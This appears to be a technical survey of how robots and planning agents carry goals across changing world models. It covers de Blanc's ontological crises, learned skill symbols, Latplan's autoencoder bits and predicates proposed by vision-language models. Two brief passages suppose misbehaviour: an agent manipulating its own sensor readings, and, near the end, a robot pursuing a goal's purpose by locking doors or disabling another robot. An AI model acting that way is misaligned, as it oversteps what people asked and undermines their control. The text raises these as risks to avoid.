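de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposes a way to carry a goal from an old world model to a new one. An ontological crisis occurs when an agent replaces its model and its goal, which refers to states of the old model, is no longer well defined.

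Each model has a finite number of states. A matrix T for each action gives the probabilities of the next state, and a matrix A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The goal is a utility function that assigns a number to every state of the old model. De Blanc looks for a matrix φ that describes each new state as a mixture of old ones. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of those old states, weighted by their shares in the mixture.

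A second matrix, which de Blanc calls φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse, translates in the other direction. A good pair lets either model stand in for the other. To predict the result of an action in the new model, the program can translate the state into the old model, predict there and translate back:

```
φ⁻¹ T_old φ  ≈  T_new     (for every action)
A_old φ      ≈  A_new     (for sensor readings)
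```

The same must hold in the opposite direction. A program starts from random matrices and changes them step by step to reduce the total mismatch, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.

In de Blanc's example, an agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor that it believes has four squares. It then learns that there are five. It can move left or right, and can sense only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The best φ from ten runs was:

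| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old utilities were 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the new ones are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the agent still heads for the right end. If the goal had been old square 2, new square 2 would have a utility of 1 and the middle square about 0.5.

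The doorway is a harder case. Let the old model have three states: clear, blocked and "robot in the next room". The only action is to drive forward, which works if the door is clear and fails if it is blocked. The robot then discovers that driving sometimes works even though its sensor reports a box, so the new model gets a fourth state for a box against the frame. Let *q* be the share of this state that φ assigns to "blocked". The old model predicts the sensor reading correctly with probability *q* and the successful drive with probability 1 − *q*, so the mismatch is:

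```
−ln q − ln(1 − q)
```

This is lowest at *q* = 0.5, so if a blocked door has a utility of 1, a box against the frame gets 0.5. If the robot has two ways of driving forward, fast and slow, with the same results, the last term counts twice and the best *q* falls to one third. The number of speeds therefore changes the utility that the translated goal assigns to a box against the frame, even though it has nothing to do with why anyone wanted the door blocked. De Blanc's method finds the closest match between two models, which is enough for the corridor because its ends are easy to match. But it can't determine how a box against the door frame should be valued when nobody has decided that.

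De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and computationally intractable for large models. The method also assumes that the agent's possible sensor readings and actions stay the same, so it can handle a new world model but not a change of sensors, such as a new camera. A designer could avoid translating the goal by defining it in terms of sensor readings. De Blanc rejects this because sensor readings are only a proxy for changes in the world, and the agent might manipulate them.

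### Symbols that a robot learns from its skills

A robot could also learn its own predicates from experience, so that nobody has to rewrite them after each change. James, Rosman and Konidaris (2019), in *Learning Portable Representations for High-Level Planning*, summarize a method that Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez published in 2018. The robot starts with a set of skills, such as walking to the end of a corridor, and tries them many times. For each skill it learns two things:

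- a precondition, which is a classifier for the states in which the skill can run;
- an effect, which is a probability distribution over the states in which the skill ends.

These are enough to calculate whether a plan will succeed, because a plan is a chain of skills in which each must end where the next can start. If a skill's result depends on where it starts, the program divides the starting states into groups until the result is roughly the same within each group.

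The symbols a robot learns depend on its skills. A robot that can drive through doors would learn to distinguish a box in the middle of a doorway from a box against the frame, because it can drive through in only one of these cases. A robot that only pushes boxes up to doors would have no reason to distinguish them. According to *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop* (Konidaris, 2015), adding new skills must result in a new representation. A goal written in the old symbols would need regrounding even if the camera and the rooms were unchanged.

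The 2018 method also ties symbols to one place. If the robot learns the coordinates from which it can open a door, those coordinates are useless in a room where the door is elsewhere. James and colleagues instead learn symbols such as "dead end ahead" from the robot's own view. The robot has the same sensors in every building, so it can reuse these symbols.

The symbols alone aren't enough for planning. In one example, a robot leaving a dead end reaches a junction with a window half the time and one without a window the other half. The outcome depends on which dead end the robot left, but it looks random because every dead end has the same symbol. James and colleagues therefore add a number to each symbol, as in dead-end(5), and the robot learns which numbered symbols lead to which in each new building. That takes far less data than learning new symbols.

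In a simulated treasure-hunting game, the robot initially needed about 1,600 recorded skill runs to learn a level well enough to plan in it. It needed 900 after four levels and about 700 after seven. *Learning Abstract and Transferable Representations for Planning* (2022) reports similar savings with symbols centered on objects as well as on the agent.

James and colleagues point out that a robot cannot use symbols based on its own view to determine whether it has reached a goal about a particular place. The roles in Agre and Chapman's programs have the same limitation. The robot would still have to learn which door is DPDPCLK. The method also relies on the sensors staying the same, so replacing the camera would remove the basis for the transfer.

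### Bits without names

Latplan, a system by Masataro Asai and colleagues, learns symbols from pictures alone. Its autoencoder uses one neural network to compress a picture into a string of bits and another to reconstruct the picture from them. A classical planner treats each bit as a statement that is true or false. Because the bits need not match any human idea, the user gives the goal as a picture, and Latplan returns the plan as a series of pictures.

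Asai and Kajino (2019), in *Towards Stable Symbol Grounding with Zero-Suppressed State AutoEncoder*, found that some of the bits an autoencoder used to encode a picture flipped between nearly identical pictures. The network had more bits than it needed, and the values of the spare ones did not affect the quality of the reconstruction. Training therefore left some of them close to the boundary between true and false, where a little noise in the picture could flip them.

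If five spare bits are effectively random, two pictures of the same scene get the same string only one time in 32. The planner may then treat one situation as several, or fail to find a path to a goal it could easily reach. Asai and Kajino added a penalty for every bit that is true, so that spare bits settle at false. They tested the change on 100 picture puzzles with added noise, using a network with 64 bits and a complete list of possible moves. The penalty raised the number solved from 6 to 48, but weaker penalties gave 10 or 33, so an engineer still has to tune it. Without noise, both versions solved all 100.

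These tests used one trained network at a time. If an engineer retrained the autoencoder for a new camera, nothing would guarantee that bit 17 kept its role, and a goal stored as bits would be meaningless. A goal stored as a picture transfers better, since the new network can encode a new photograph of the same scene. But a photograph of BOX2 in the doorway also shows where BOX1 is, and the planner has no way to determine that BOX1's position is irrelevant to the goal.

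### Predicates that a vision-language model proposes

Vision-language models can produce predicates with readable names. *SkillWrapper* (2025) has a model compare pairs of skill runs and propose a predicate that explains the difference. Its examples, from a single robot arm and a two-armed robot, include GripperEmpty, PlateIsDirty and LidOff. A model then classifies each predicate as true or false from camera images.

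Proposing predicates was harder than judging them. GPT-5 and the open model Qwen3 judged predicates about equally well on 15 images, but GPT-5 was much more reliable at proposing them. Fifteen images are too few to reveal a modest difference in judging, and both models are older than GPT-6. Still, the result suggests that an engineer could use a strong model once to propose the predicates and a cheaper one to judge them while the robot works.

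*ExoPredicator* (2025) adds a test of whether predicates are useful for planning. A model proposes new predicates from a successful run and the robot's goal predicate. The system keeps the set that lets a planner use less computation to find plans similar to successful demonstrations. If those demonstrations included trips through doors, a predicate for passage would probably score well. However, the system assumes that the robot already has every object feature it needs, so it selects predicates without grounding them in images. *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (2025) also uses pre-trained models to discover predicates for planning.

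An engineer can reground a symbol by asking the same question about pictures from a new camera, without collecting new labels. But "Is the doorway blocked?" is as ambiguous as the predicate BLOCKED. Asking "Could a robot 2 feet wide drive through?" removes the ambiguity, but then the model has to estimate the gap from a picture, and such models often get positions wrong.

### What to do when the readings disagree

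Asking a person is the most direct remedy, and it takes few questions if the robot chooses them well. An answer about a picture of a box against the frame eliminates one of the two readings, while a picture of a box in the middle doesn't help because both readings give the same answer. With eight candidate readings, three questions can be enough if each answer rules out half of those that remain. The method fails if the right reading isn't among the candidates, or if the person has never thought about the case and answers arbitrarily.

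If nobody is available, the robot can keep both readings and act only where they agree. It would push the box to within 9 inches of the middle, which blocks the door under both readings. It would drive through a doorway only if there was no box in it and enough room to pass. This requires some extra pushing and a few detours, but leaving the wrong door open would be much worse.

Sometimes, though, no state satisfies both readings. In Shakey's model, the door between the ramp room and the hallway is 7 feet wide. A 2.5-foot box in the middle of it leaves 2.25 feet on each side, so one box can't keep the platform out, no matter where the box is. A cautious robot would find no plan, even if a box in front of the door was all the person wanted.

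The purpose of the goal can decide such cases. The passage reading is better for planning a route. If a person wants a box in the doorway as a sign that the room is closed, the position reading is better and the gap doesn't matter. A stated purpose also covers cases nobody listed, such as the row of chairs.

But a purpose such as "keep robots out" also needs grounding, because it depends on which robots are meant. If a lab replaces Shakey with a machine 1 foot wide, a box in the middle of the doorway no longer keeps it out, and the robot doing the blocking would have to find a wider box. A robot that pursues the purpose directly might also lock the door or disable the other robot, neither of which the person asked for. It is safer to use the purpose only to choose between readings of the original formula, and to ask a person before any action that is hard to undo.

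People forget why they set a goal, or they leave the project. When somebody writes the formula, it is easiest to also record its purpose and a few labeled pictures of awkward cases, such as a box against the frame.
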